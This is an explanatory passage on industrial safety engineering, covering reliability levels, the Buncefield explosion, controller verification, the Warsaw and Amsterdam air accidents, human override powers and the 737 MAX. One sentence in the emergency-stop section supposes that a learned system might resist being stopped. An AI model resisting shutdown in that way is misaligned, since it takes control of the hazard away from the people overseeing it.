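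The standards sort safety functions into four *safety integrity levels* (SILs) according to how reliable they must be. For functions that rarely have to act, the bands are as follows.

| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Hazardous events prevented |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | At least 9 in 10 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | At least 99 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | At least 999 in 1,000 |
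| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | At least 9,999 in 10,000 |

For functions that act more than once a year or continuously, the bands use the rate of dangerous failures per hour instead. A person who responds to an alarm can also be part of a safety function. In *Control systems*, Britain's Health and Safety Executive gives 0.1 as the typical probability that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the right action, and 0.01 as the lowest achievable with exceptional care.

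Suppose that the tank's cut-out develops 0.01 undetected dangerous failures a year, or one in a hundred years, and that a technician tests it every year and repairs any fault. Call the failure rate λ and the test interval *T*. Just after a test, the cut-out works. After a time *t*, the chance that it has failed is about λ*t*, so over the year it climbs from 0 to 0.01. The average is

λ*T*/2 = 0.01 × 1/2 = 0.005,

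which falls in the SIL 2 band. If the thermostat fails and overheats the water once every ten years, the cut-out fails to stop it at a rate of 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005 a year, or once in 2,000 years.

That calculation assumes that whatever causes a demand does not also disable the cut-out. Suppose one in five demands comes from the thermostat's sensor reading low, and a manufacturer connects the cut-out to the same sensor. Each of these failures then overheats the water without triggering the cut-out. They happen 0.02 times a year, forty times the rate just calculated for all causes together. The IEC's clause on shared devices addresses this situation.

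A second cut-out with its own sensor and contacts should help a great deal. The chance that both have failed by time *t* is (λ*t*)², and its average over the year is

(λ*T*)²/3 = 0.0001/3 ≈ 0.00003.

Multiplying 0.005 by 0.005 gives a figure that is slightly too low, because the chance of having failed is highest for both cut-outs at the same time, just before the annual test.

The formula also assumes that the two cut-outs fail independently, but they may come from the same faulty batch, corrode in the same damp cupboard or suffer from the same technician's mistake. A *common-cause failure* is one event that disables several supposedly independent parts. If 5% of the failures have a shared cause, they contribute 0.05 × 0.005 = 0.00025. The remaining 95% contribute about 0.00003, as before, so the total is about 0.0003.

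| Arrangement | Average probability of failure on demand | Failures to stop overheating, per year | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cut-out | 0.005 | 0.0005 | SIL 2 |
| Two, fully independent | 0.00003 | 0.000003 | SIL 4 |
| Two, 5% shared causes | 0.0003 | 0.00003 | SIL 3 |
| Three, 5% shared causes | 0.00025 | 0.000025 | SIL 3 |

With two cut-outs, shared causes account for about 90% of the remaining probability of failure. Adding the second cut-out reduces the failure probability by a factor of about 18, compared with 150 if the two were fully independent. A third identical cut-out achieves almost nothing, because an event that disables two of them will probably disable the third. In this example, shared causes matter as much as independent ones once they make up only about 0.7% of failures. The 5% share of failures from shared causes is an assumption chosen for the example, and engineers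 have much less evidence about this share than about how often a relay fails.

A different kind of device therefore often adds more protection than another copy. Criterion 22 requires nuclear designers to use such diversity "to the extent practical". The relief valve provides this diversity, but diversity does not guarantee independence. IEC asks designers to consider whether the material that blocks a relief valve could also block the protection system's sensors, as limescale does in the tank.

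Testing the two cut-outs six months apart also halves the contribution of shared faults, provided that a technician who finds a fault in one immediately checks the other for it. A shared fault then lasts six months at most.

The 2003 edition of the IEC standard normally requires a SIL 2 function to have enough duplicate sensors and switches to work after one has failed dangerously. The single cut-out would therefore not qualify on its calculated figure of 0.005 alone. The standard allows an exception for devices with a record of previous use and tightly restricted settings. The standard's reasons for the general rule are that designs depend on many assumptions and that failure rates are uncertain. It also discourages SIL 4 functions in process plants because such reliability is hard to maintain, and it advises designers to make the process itself safer or add other layers of protection.

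### Buncefield

Early on 11 December 2005, petrol overflowed from a tank at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire and exploded. The tank had a level gauge for routine filling and an independent switch to stop an overfill, but neither worked. *Buncefield*, the official account that the British regulators (the Competent Authority) published in 2011 after the criminal trials, explains why both failed.

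Tank 912 could hold 6 million litres. A gauge displayed the level in the control room, where three alarms, all using the gauge's signal, warned of a rising level. A separate high-level switch, set above the alarms, was supposed to close the valves on the incoming pipelines and sound its own alarm. The gauge and the supervisors together did the job of the water tank's thermostat, and the switch did the job of its cut-out.

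The night went as follows:

1. At 18:50 on 10 December, petrol began to flow into the tank.
2. At 03:05 the gauge stuck. The display showed a constant level while the tank went on filling, so none of the three alarms could sound.
3. The petrol reached the high-level switch, which did not respond.
4. By 05:37 petrol was spilling from vents in the roof. It formed a vapour cloud that spread to about 360 metres across.
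5. At 06:01 somebody who had learned of the cloud pressed the fire alarm button, which also started the firewater pump. The cloud exploded almost immediately, probably because the pump made a spark.

By then, more than 250,000 litres had escaped. The explosion injured over 40 people but killed nobody, partly because the neighbouring industrial estate was quiet early on a Sunday. The fire burned for five days.

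The gauge had stuck 14 times since the tank returned to service at the end of August. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle, and sometimes called in the maintenance contractor, Motherwell Control Systems. Nobody established why it kept sticking or recorded the 14 failures in the electronic defect log.

The switch failed because of a small lever. When the petrol rose, the tank's floating lid was supposed to lift a weight, which raised a magnet and operated the switch. Raising the lever simulated a full tank, so technicians could test the switch without filling the tank. The lever was meant to be horizontal in normal use. The same model could also be installed to detect a low level, and technicians then tested it by lowering the lever. In a high-level switch like Tank 912's, lowering the lever disabled the switch.

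A padlock was supposed to hold the lever horizontal. The manufacturer, TAV Engineering, did not explain this to Motherwell or to the site's operator. Motherwell's staff apparently thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering, and they installed the switch without it. After a test, the lever could then stay in the lower position or drop into it under its own weight. Gravity could therefore disable the protection, whereas it returned Hadaway's safer railway signal to "danger". After the accident, TAV added a pin that stops the lever from going below horizontal.

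The test itself could therefore disable the switch. The formula λ*T*/2 assumes that a test finds faults and leaves the device working, so a shorter test interval improves the result. At Buncefield, more frequent tests would have given technicians more opportunities to leave the lever down.

The alarms did not count as extra layers because they depended on the same gauge. The gauge and the switch were physically separate and failed in different ways, so a diagram of the equipment would have shown two independent layers. But both depended on the same contractor, which installed the switch without understanding it and maintained the gauge without investigating its faults. The site's managers did not supervise this work closely enough to notice either problem. Each layer also made the other's weakness seem less urgent. According to the Competent Authority, the unreliable gauge made the site more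 dependent on the switch, and the switch was often inoperable, which made the site more dependent on the gauge. In 2004 the site used Tank 912 for about three months although staff knew that its previous switch did not work.

The supervisors also used the alarms as ordinary controls, waiting for one to sound as they filled a tank. When storage space was short, they sometimes let the level rise past the highest of the three alarms. A warning that staff expect several times a week no longer adds a separate layer of protection. On the night of the accident no alarm sounded, so they assumed that the tank still had room.

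Comparing the gauge reading with the flow of petrol into the tank could have revealed that the gauge was stuck, because the level should rise unless at least as much petrol is flowing out. According to the official account, later versions of the gauge system could raise an alarm for such a mismatch. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) reports instead that the installed system already had this function, but nobody had set it up correctly for Tank 912. Either way, the depot had no working check of this kind.

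### Design errors

Buncefield illustrates a general objection to the calculations above. A failure rate of 0.01 a year describes random hardware faults, such as a burnt-out coil or a broken spring. Engineers can estimate it by counting failures among many similar parts. A lever with a dangerous position is a design error, and every switch of that model has it from the first day. The IEC calls such failures *systematic*, and neither a second identical switch nor better components would prevent them. An engineer could have calculated an excellent SIL figure for the switch on Tank 912 from reliable data about its magnet and contacts, but that figure would not have accounted for the lever's design.

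IEC 61508, the general standard, which IEC is revising for a third edition, sets more than a probability of failure for each SIL. It also sets requirements for how people specify, design, review, test and modify the equipment, and these become stricter as the level rises. The requirements are meant to prevent design errors or find them early, including errors in the specification itself. IEC does not claim to measure how well they do this. According to a note in the 2003 edition of IEC 61511, people could assess many systematic causes of failure only qualitatively, given the state of knowledge at the time.

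The history of the switch partly supports this reply. The Competent Authority concluded that a rigorous review of the design changes could have eliminated the fault early, and the eventual remedy was a single pin. But a SIL 3 label combines a calculated probability of random failure with a judgement that the designers worked carefully enough, and even after a completed review, nobody can derive from that judgement how many errors remain. The figure of 0.0003 for two cut-outs is therefore best read as a lower limit on the failure probability, because design errors add an unknown amount.

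Procedures, like cut-outs, can fail unnoticed. Total, the oil company that ran the depot day to day, had given the site a Loss Control Manual. The Competent Authority judged that the accident might well not have happened if staff had followed the manual's systems. Auditors who visited the site concentrated on whether such systems existed and did not check whether anyone used them.

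## What can be proved about a finite-state controller

An engineer can sometimes prove that a small controller is free of one particular kind of design error, although nobody can calculate how many design errors remain in a safety device. A finite-state controller has a fixed list of states, so the engineer can write down a safety rule and check it against every state the controller can reach.

### Checking every transition

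Suppose that the tank gets a new controller with three states: Off, Heating and Locked out. The heater is on only in Heating. Once a second the controller takes in the temperature reading, a health signal that reports sensor faults such as a broken wire, and the position of a reset button. It then applies the first of these rules that fits:

1. If the sensor is unhealthy or the reading is above 80 °C, go to Locked out.
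2. If the state is Locked out, go to Off if somebody is pressing reset, and otherwise stay.
3. If the state is Off, go to Heating if the reading is below 58 °C, and otherwise stay.
4. If the state is Heating, go to Off if the reading is above 62 °C, and otherwise stay.

The safety rule is that the controller must never heat when the temperature is above the 80 °C limit. The thresholds divide the readings into four bands: below 58, 58 to 62, above 62 and up to 80, and above 80. The health signal and the button have two values each, so there are 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations of inputs. Each can occur in any of the three states, giving 48 transitions.

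| Current state | Inputs | Next state | Transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Sensor unhealthy, or reading above 80 °C | Locked out | 30 |
| Locked out | Healthy, 80 °C or below, reset pressed | Off | 3 |
| Locked out | Healthy, 80 °C or below, reset not pressed | Locked out | 3 |
| Off | Healthy, below 58 °C | Heating | 2 |
| Off | Healthy, 58 to 80 °C | Off | 4 |
| Heating | Healthy, above 62 and up to 80 °C | Off | 2 |
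| Heating | Healthy, 62 °C or below | Heating | 4 |

Only six transitions end in Heating, and in all six the reading is 62 °C or lower, so the controller satisfies the rule. This holds for input sequences of any length, because every step starts in one of three states and the table covers all three. Testing could not establish this, because the controller can receive 16⁶⁰ (about 10⁷²) different sequences of inputs in one minute.

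The check also finds mistakes that testers might miss. Suppose the designer makes reset lead straight to Heating and puts that rule first. A tester who waits for the water to cool before pressing the reset button sees nothing wrong. But the table contains a transition from Locked out to Heating when the reading is above 80 °C. If somebody tapes the button down, the controller alternates between the two states every second and the heater runs half the time. At 80 °C, that still warms the water by about 0.3 °C a minute.

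A controller that never left Off would also satisfy the safety rule. Engineers therefore write a second kind of rule, which states what must happen and how soon. For the tank, this rule might be that a controller in Off, with a healthy sensor and a reading below 58 °C, must start heating at the next step. The table shows that the controller satisfies this rule too.

### A correct proof and boiling water

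If the sensor sticks at 60 °C while the heater is on, the health signal stays normal because the reading is possible. Every second the controller applies rule 4 and stays in Heating because 60 is not above 62. The water passes 80 °C after about 21 minutes, even though all of the controller's roughly 1,260 transitions in that time were correct.

The proof is correct, but it covers the sensor reading, and the safety rule was meant to cover the water temperature. The engineer must therefore also assume a maximum sensor error, which can be worked out from the table. The controller heats only when the reading is 62 °C or lower, so the water is below the limit as long as the sensor reads no more than 18 °C too low. The engineer must also assume that the heater is off whenever the controller is in Off, which is false if the relay contacts have welded together.

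A working sensor can be misleading. *Control*, a chapter of the accident collection *What Went Wrong?*, describes a water supply that was also used for firefighting. A low-pressure alarm was supposed to warn staff to bring in another supply. When somebody shut off the water by mistake, pressure trapped in the pipe kept the alarm from sounding. The instrument measured the pressure correctly, but the designers had wanted it to show whether water was available.

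Engineers can include such faults in the proof by adding the water's true temperature to the model, letting the sensor stick at any moment, and checking the rule again. The rule no longer holds, so the designer has to change the controller. One remedy is to make the controller lock out whenever five minutes of heating have not raised the reading by at least 2 °C, which would catch the stuck sensor before the water reached about 70 °C. The Buncefield depot lacked a working check of this kind on its petrol gauge. The check can also cause false lockouts, because running a bath lets cold water into the tank and the reading may fall even though the heater and sensor are working.

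### Finding the faults and searching the states

A failure mode and effects analysis, like the earlier one for the tank, is a good source of faults to add. It usually considers failures one at a time because the number of combinations grows quickly. A device with 20 possible failures has 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. An analyst who has never thought of trapped pressure will also leave it out of the analysis.

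*Model checking* automates the kind of search done by hand in the 48-row check. An engineer describes the controller and its surroundings as states and transitions, and writes the rule in a formal language. A program then starts from the initial state, works out every state that can follow, then every state that can follow those, and stops when it finds nothing new. If some state breaks the rule, the program prints the sequence of steps that led there. This is often more useful to a designer than a proof, because it shows what to repair.

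The difficulty is the number of states. To apply the five-minute check, the tank controller has to remember the starting reading and count up to 300 seconds. With readings in whole degrees from 0 to 110, the Heating state becomes 111 × 300 = 33,300 states. Forty on-off signals give about a trillion combinations. Model checkers reduce the work by handling large sets of states as a single formula, and engineers leave out details that they believe do not affect the rule. If they are wrong about a detail, the proof may not hold for the real controller.

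### Where control systems go wrong

A proof can show that a design obeys its specification, but the specification may be wrong. The best-known evidence on how often wrong specifications lead to accidents comes from *Out of control* (2003), a report by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE). It keeps the analysis of the 1995 first edition unchanged, and HSE maintains that the lessons still apply.

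FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* (2004) reports that the booklet covers 34 incidents. It describes 12 in detail, including a fatal crushing, an amputation, an acid spillage and the listing of a drilling rig, and summarises the other 22 with their primary and secondary causes. HSE classified each incident by the phase of the system's life in which its primary cause arose. The incident counts below are calculated from the percentages.

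| Phase of the primary cause | Share | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning | 21% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

HSE did not pick these accidents at random. It chose case studies to show that people could have prevented obvious defects, and the sample excludes the many badly specified systems that never hurt anybody. Even if this were a random sample of control-system accidents, the true share for specification could plausibly be anywhere from 29% to 61%. Its lead over later changes would also be uncertain, because if the two phases were equally common causes, chance alone would produce a gap of 15 to 7 or wider about one time in eight.

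Choosing one phase for each incident also takes judgement. Design, installation and maintenance all contributed to the failure of the overfill switch at Buncefield, so an analyst could justify placing it in any of three rows of the table. With hindsight, an analyst can easily describe almost any accident as the result of a missing requirement.

The 34 cases show that systems can meet their specifications and still injure people, and that this is not a freak event. A proof that the design matches the specification would have been most useful for the five incidents in the design row, and perhaps for some of the seven that followed later changes. An article in the trade publication IPESearch, about safety systems from the instrument maker Endress+Hauser, claims that random failures have become rarer over the past three decades while design and procedural failures have not declined as fast. The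 company sells such equipment, but engineers would expect this pattern, because more reliable components do not correct a faulty requirement.

### Warsaw, 1993

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320, flight 2904, ran off the end of a wet runway in Warsaw. One of the pilots and one of the 64 passengers died. According to the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), the aircraft was serviceable. Its braking equipment operated according to its rules, which kept most of it from working for nine seconds.

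An airliner stops on a runway using wheel brakes, thrust reversers and ground spoilers. The reversers redirect the engines' thrust forwards. The spoilers are panels that rise from the wings and destroy their lift, so that the aircraft's full weight rests on its wheels. Either could cause a crash if it deployed in the air, so the A320's logic prevented them from deploying until there were signs that the aircraft had landed.

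| Equipment | Condition |
|---|---|
| Ground spoilers | Shock absorbers compressed on both main landing gears, or wheels on both turning faster than 72 knots |
| Thrust reversers | Shock absorbers compressed on both main landing gears |
| Wheel brakes | Wheels on both main landing gears turning faster than 80% of a computed reference speed |

Other aircraft had reported windshear, a sudden change of wind, so the crew approached about 20 knots faster than normal. The control tower reported a wind that would have been partly a headwind. But a storm front was crossing the airport, and they touched down with a tailwind of about 18 knots, above the limit of 10. They landed with the right wing low to counter what they took to be a crosswind. The right wheels touched 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway, and the left wheels did not register contact until 1,525 metres.

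During those nine seconds the left shock absorber was not compressed, so the reversers stayed locked. The wheels were probably sliding on a film of water instead of spinning up, which meant that the other condition for releasing the spoilers was not met and the brakes were delayed. The pilot tried to brake without effect and asked his colleague to help, but the crew could not override the lock on the spoilers and reversers. Once the system registered the left wheels, the spoilers and reversers began to work, and the brakes followed about four seconds later. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment 90 metres later.

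Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, explained why the shock absorbers took so long to compress. Each needs a load of about 6.3 tonnes, or 12.6 tonnes for both. At 149 knots the wings still carried 49.5 tonnes of the aircraft's weight of just under 59 tonnes, which left 9.3 tonnes on the wheels. Even a level landing at that speed would have delayed the spoilers and reversers by about four seconds. The logic worked at speeds up to 23 knots above normal, and Lufthansa's manual allowed pilots to add 20, which left a margin of three knots for gusts.

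The Polish investigators named the crew's decisions as the cause, because the pilots continued a landing they could still have abandoned. They added that the aircraft's design and gaps in its operating manual had affected what the crew did. They also recommended that the manufacturer study an emergency way to use the spoilers and reversers regardless of the logic's output.

Leyman, an aeronautical engineer who had worked with Airbus, estimated the distance the aircraft would have needed to stop under different conditions. He had to guess some of the aerodynamic data, but his model closely reproduced the actual speed at the end of the runway. In the actual conditions, the aircraft needed about 3,160 metres. If the logic had accepted one main landing gear and the nose wheel, as on the later A330 and A340, it would have needed 2,745 metres and stopped just before the end of the runway. If the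 crew had landed level and kept within Lufthansa's own limits for speed and tailwind, it would have needed only 2,225 metres, because the shock absorbers would have compressed at once. These estimates support Leyman's conclusion that it was not profitable to pick out a single cause.

The logic obeyed the rule that spoilers must not deploy in flight, but it broke the rule that they must deploy promptly once the aircraft has landed. A model checker could have found the Warsaw sequence, but only if someone had defined "landed" by something other than the shock absorbers and wheels, and had included a fast landing on one wheel and a flooded runway in the model. Under the logic's own definition, the aircraft had not yet landed, so the checker would have found no violation.

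Writing the logic down formally can expose gaps before anybody runs a search. In *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams*, Ladkin redrew the flight crew manual's description of the brakes in a formal notation that shows conditions and the actions that change them. This helped him identify ambiguities and missing information in the description. His result doesn't show that the software was ambiguous, because he analysed the manual.

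### Amsterdam, 2009

The crash of Turkish Airlines flight 1951 resembles the case of the stuck sensor in the tank. The Boeing 737-800 was approaching Amsterdam on 25 February 2009 with 135 people on board. It had two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground. The left one read −8 feet while the aircraft was still well above the ground. The Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010) describes what followed.

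1. The left altimeter system classed the false reading as valid. The autothrottle, which sets engine power, used that altimeter unless the system reported an error, so it did not switch to the right one.
2. Below 27 feet, with the flaps set for landing, the autothrottle was designed to enter a mode called "retard flare" and cut the power for touchdown. These conditions now appeared to be met, and it reduced both engines to minimum thrust.
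3. The autopilot was using the right altimeter, which worked. To stay on the descent path with too little thrust, it kept raising the nose, and the aircraft slowed down.
4. The speed fell below the selected 144 knots at a height of 750 feet. The displays showed this, but the crew were still working through the landing checklist and did not react.
5. At 460 feet a device shook the control column to warn that the wings were about to stall, meaning to lose most of their lift. The first officer pushed the throttles forward, but the captain took over at that moment and the autothrottle pulled them back.
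6. The crew selected full power nine seconds after the warning. By then the aircraft had stalled at about 350 feet, too low to recover.

Nine people died, including all three pilots. The Dutch Safety Board found that the faulty altimeter had caused the autothrottle to cut power too early, and that the crew had failed to monitor the speed and carry out the recovery procedure correctly. The airline's rules required them to abandon the approach at 1,000 feet because they had not finished preparing to land. Lacagnina (2010) quotes the Board as calling the accident "the result of a convergence of circumstances", which included air traffic control's handling of the flight.

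An engineer could have proved that the autothrottle never enters the landing mode unless the height reading is below 27 feet, and the proof would have been correct on the day of the crash. A better check would have compared that reading with the right altimeter's. The comparison would not have shown which reading was wrong, but the disagreement would have been enough for the autothrottle to disconnect and alert the crew. The Boeing 737 MAX accidents of 2018 and 2019 also began with software that acted on a false reading from a single sensor.

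Boeing already knew something about the problem in 2004, when it added a warning to a guide that crews consult before departure. The warning told them not to use the associated autopilot or autothrottle for landing if a radio altimeter was out of order. After the crash, the Dutch Safety Board asked whether the warning should also apply in flight. Boeing answered that a checklist has to start from a fault that the crew can readily identify, and this fault had produced no alert. That is a reasonable requirement for a checklist, but it also means that the crew were the only safeguard against a fault that the aircraft had no way to alert them to. The Board thought that Boeing should have informed pilots in 2004 by some other route.

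### Accidents without a failed component

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that cases like Warsaw call for a different theory of accidents. In *Engineering a Safer World*, she maintains that safety is a property of a whole system, unlike reliability, which is a property of its parts. Reliable parts can interact in a way that kills people, and a system with unreliable parts can be safe if they fail harmlessly. Analysts who ask only which part failed will therefore miss some accidents, and they will miss more as software takes over more functions, because software does not wear out.

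Her alternative, called STAMP, treats accidents as failures of control. Each controller, whether a device, a person or an organisation, acts on something below it, receives feedback, and relies on a model of what it controls. An accident can happen when that model stops matching reality. At Warsaw the braking logic in effect treated the aircraft as still flying, and at Amsterdam the autothrottle treated it as almost on the ground. The book analyses a friendly-fire accident the same way, from the aircraft's controllers to the radar operators and the levels of command above them.

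In the related method of analysis, the analyst asks when it would be dangerous to omit each control action, carry it out, do it too early or too late, or stop it too soon. For the A320's spoilers, the analyst would immediately identify deploying them too late after landing as a danger.

Engineers who defend component-based analysis reply that Leveson defines failure too narrowly. If equipment fails whenever it does not do what its users need, the spoilers failed at Warsaw, and an analysis of functions instead of parts would list that failure. These engineers add that nobody relies on parts lists alone, since the safety standards also regulate specification, review and testing. Gruhn (2020), in *Bayesian analysis improves functional safety*, similarly warns that calculations based on random hardware failures give very low accident probabilities that nobody can prove. Defenders also make the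 practical argument that parts still break, as the altimeter did at Amsterdam, and that an engineer can tell when a list of parts is complete but has no comparable test for a list of interactions.

The dispute over the word "failure" matters less than whether a method leads people to the right scenario in time. On that measure, the component analysts have a stronger case than the Warsaw accident first suggests. An ordinary failure analysis of the A320 would include a broken sensor on the left shock absorber and would list its effect as reversers that stay locked after landing, as they did at Warsaw. But an engineer would judge the likelihood from how rarely such sensors break, when it really depended on how often crews land fast, on one wheel, in heavy rain. Leveson's method makes it more natural to ask about the landing, but somebody would still have to work out that 9.3 tonnes on the wheels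 would not compress two shock absorbers that needed 12.6.

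## Kinds of human override and their limits

A person who notices an accident developing in a way no analyst foresaw may still be able to step in. An *override* is a human action that takes precedence over the automation. The term covers several powers, some of which make equipment more dangerous. Pressing a stop button makes equipment safer, for example, but fitting a wire across a cut-out leaves it unprotected.

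### Five powers

| Power | Who may use it | What it must not do | How normal operation returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping the equipment | Anyone who sees a danger | Create a new hazard | Somebody releases the stop button, then gives a separate start command |
| Resetting after a trip | Someone who has looked for the cause | Hold off a trip while the danger lasts | Operation may resume once the cause has gone |
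| Taking manual control | A trained operator | Disable the protection system | The operator deliberately hands control back |
| Bypassing protection | Authorised staff, for a stated time | Leave a hazard with no protection | The bypass expires, or a technician removes it and tests the function |
| Changing a setpoint | The user, within fixed limits | Change the trip limit as well | The user restores the recorded value |

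Anyone in the house may switch off the tank's heater at the wall. If the thermostat breaks, a plumber might fit a hand switch so that the household can still heat water. The switch should replace only the thermostat's relay and leave the 80 °C cut-out in the circuit, because somebody will eventually forget to turn the heater off. Someone who wants hotter water may turn the thermostat up to 65 °C, but the dial must not also move the cut-out's limit. If it did, a user who turned the dial to 90 °C would remove the protection without meaning to.

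### Emergency stops

ISO (2006) defined an emergency stop as a function that a person starts with a single action, and the 2015 edition of the standard, ISO 13850, keeps that requirement. The hazard may come from a malfunction, human error, unsuitable material or normal operation, so the person pressing the button doesn't have to work out the cause. The stop overrides all the machine's other functions. According to Leuze, a machine sensor manufacturer, people must recognise the device without thinking and be able to operate it easily at all times, which is why the button is red on a yellow background. The emergency stop should stop the entire machine unless that would cause other hazards.

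IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories.

| Category | What happens | Allowed for an emergency stop? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The power to the moving parts goes off at once | Yes |
| 1 | The controls bring the machine to rest, then the power goes off | Yes |
| 2 | The controls bring the machine to rest and the power stays on | No |

Suppose that a heavy drum turns at 3,000 revolutions a minute. A category 0 stop, which cuts the power immediately, lets the drum coast for 60 seconds and turn about 1,500 more times. A category 1 stop, which uses the motor to brake the drum before cutting the power, takes 5 seconds and about 125 turns. But braking needs a working motor drive, and the drive may be what has failed. A designer can add a timer that cuts the power after 6 seconds whatever the drive is doing. If the faulty drive kept the drum at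 full speed until then, the drum would take 66 seconds to stop instead of 60. The extra 6 seconds are a small drawback compared with normally stopping 55 seconds sooner.

A category 2 stop is useful for a robot arm that has to hold a load during a pause. It is unsuitable for an emergency because a fault in the drive could move the arm again while somebody is reaching in to help.

An emergency stop cannot replace guards, because someone has to notice the danger and reach the button, and a trapped worker may be unable to reach it. According to ANSI, which sells the standard in the United States, it exempts hand-held and hand-operated machines, as well as machines where an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. An emergency stop also works only if the equipment does not resist it, which is true of a relay but may not be true of every learned system.

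### Why tripping is easier than preventing a trip

Much safety practice lets a person trip the equipment at any time but makes it hard to hold off a trip. The reason is that the two possible mistakes have very different costs. Let *C* be the cost of an unnecessary trip, *A* the cost of the accident, and *p* the probability that the danger is real. Tripping is the better choice when

*pA* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*A*.

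If a needless trip of the tank costs £50 for a call-out and an explosion would cost £500,000, the heater should be switched off whenever the chance that the water is overheating is above 1 in 10,000. An operator who is only slightly worried should therefore switch it off, and has to be more than 99.99% sure that the water is not overheating to keep it running. Even if 99% of a cut-out's trips are false, the operator should not ignore one, because a 1% chance of overheating is still far above the threshold.

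The calculation assumes that the trip prevents the accident and does no serious harm itself. An unnecessary shutdown of an airliner's engines in flight could do as much harm as the accident, in which case the asymmetry disappears.

Many manual resets have the asymmetry built into their mechanism. In a *trip-free* cut-out, the reset button acts on the contacts only through a latch, which releases whenever the water is too hot, so taping the button down cannot keep the contacts closed. Similarly, a household circuit breaker's contacts open on a short circuit even if someone holds the lever at "on". Without this feature, someone could use the reset button to bypass the cut-out indefinitely.

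IEEE 603, a standard for nuclear plant safety systems whose 1991 edition became part of US regulations, applies the same asymmetry to reactors. Operators must be able to start the system's automatic protective actions by hand from the control room. Once an action has begun, by hand or automatically, it must continue to completion, although the standard permits deliberate intervention. An operator therefore can't cancel a shutdown just by releasing a switch. Stopping halfway might leave valves half open and the plant in a condition that nobody had analysed. Returning to normal after the action is complete takes a further deliberate step.

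The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's 1973 guide *Manual Initiation of Protective Actions* already required that a protective action, once started, go to completion. Under the guide, manual initiation should depend on a minimum of equipment, and no single failure in the manual, automatic or shared parts should prevent protective action.

According to the NRC's *Generic Implications of ATWS Events at the Salem Nuclear Plant*, operators at Salem Unit 1 in New Jersey tripped the reactor by hand on 22 February 1983 and again on 25 February, each time after both of its trip breakers had failed to open on an automatic signal. The automatic signal worked by cutting the voltage to a relay in each breaker. This arrangement was fail-safe in principle, but improper maintenance had left the relays badly worn. The manual switch also energised a separate coil that opened the breaker, so it did not depend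 on the worn relay.

If both routes had run through one computer, a software fault could have blocked both. The 1973 guide did not address digital systems, and NRC staff later gave this as one reason for revising it.

### Bypasses and changed limits

Some bypasses are necessary for normal operation. A reactor that trips on low pressure could never start from cold without one, because the pressure is low until the plant warms up. IEEE 603 therefore lets the operator start an operating bypass, but only under conditions the designer has defined. If the plant leaves those conditions, the safety system must automatically remove the bypass, restore the conditions or start the protective action.

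A maintenance bypass takes equipment out of service for testing or repair, and the rest of the system must still provide protection. Suppose a reactor trips when any two of four sensors read high. With one sensor bypassed, two of the remaining three must read high, so the system can tolerate another failure. If there were only three sensors, the same bypass would leave two, and both would have to work. The technician could instead set the disconnected sensor's channel to "high", so that either of the other two could trip the reactor. The system could then tolerate the failure of one of them, but a false trip would be more likely.

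The standard also requires the control room to display bypasses, because a bypass the next shift doesn't know about is equivalent to a hidden fault. The NRC later proposed its own conditions on maintenance bypasses when it considered adopting the 2009 edition.

Changing a trip limit can amount to a partial bypass. Under NRC guidance, reviewers of reactor designs examine the selector switches that change trip levels for different operating modes, as well as switches on certain valves that change trip levels to more conservative values. A designer can safely let equipment tighten a limit automatically, because the worst result is usually a false trip. Loosening a limit should require a person's decision and a check that the plant is in the right condition.

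### The argument for override

People defend override by arguing that designers cannot foresee everything, and that a person on the spot sees what the sensors miss, can act in time and will judge better than fixed rules. The Warsaw pilots had better information than the braking logic used, but they had no way to override it. The argument therefore holds only if the controls also give the person enough power over the hazard, a premise that is easy to overlook.

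### The Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAXs, and in both a fixed-rule function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false sensor reading.

MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It was meant to improve the aircraft's handling at a high *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the air. It operated only when the pilots were flying manually with the flaps up. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. According to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian investigators' account of the Lion Air accident, that sensor read about 21° too high. The pilots had four ways to interfere with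 MCAS.

| Action | Effect |
|---|---|
| Pull the control column back | Raised the nose but did not stop MCAS |
| Press the electric trim switch | Stopped and reversed the movement, but MCAS could start again five seconds later |
| Move the cutout switches | Disconnected the motor and left a hand-operated wheel |
| Extend the flaps | Prevented MCAS from operating |

On earlier 737s, pulling the column back interrupted any nose-down movement of the stabiliser. Boeing disabled this function while MCAS was active, because MCAS had to move the stabiliser nose-down even when the pilot was pulling back. The manuals did not mention MCAS, so the pilots could not have known that this override was gone or that extending the flaps would stop MCAS. The Lion Air crew extended the flaps for a time, but MCAS resumed when they retracted them.

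Boeing had considered the possibility of a false activation. It assumed that pilots would respond within three seconds and could control the aircraft with the column alone, and it rated the effect in normal flight as "major" instead of the more serious "hazardous". A major failure is allowed a probability of up to 1 in 100,000, compared with 1 in 10 million for a hazardous one. KNKT found that the lower rating was why a second sensor was not required, so the assumption that pilots could override the system helped justify a design in which they were more likely to need to.

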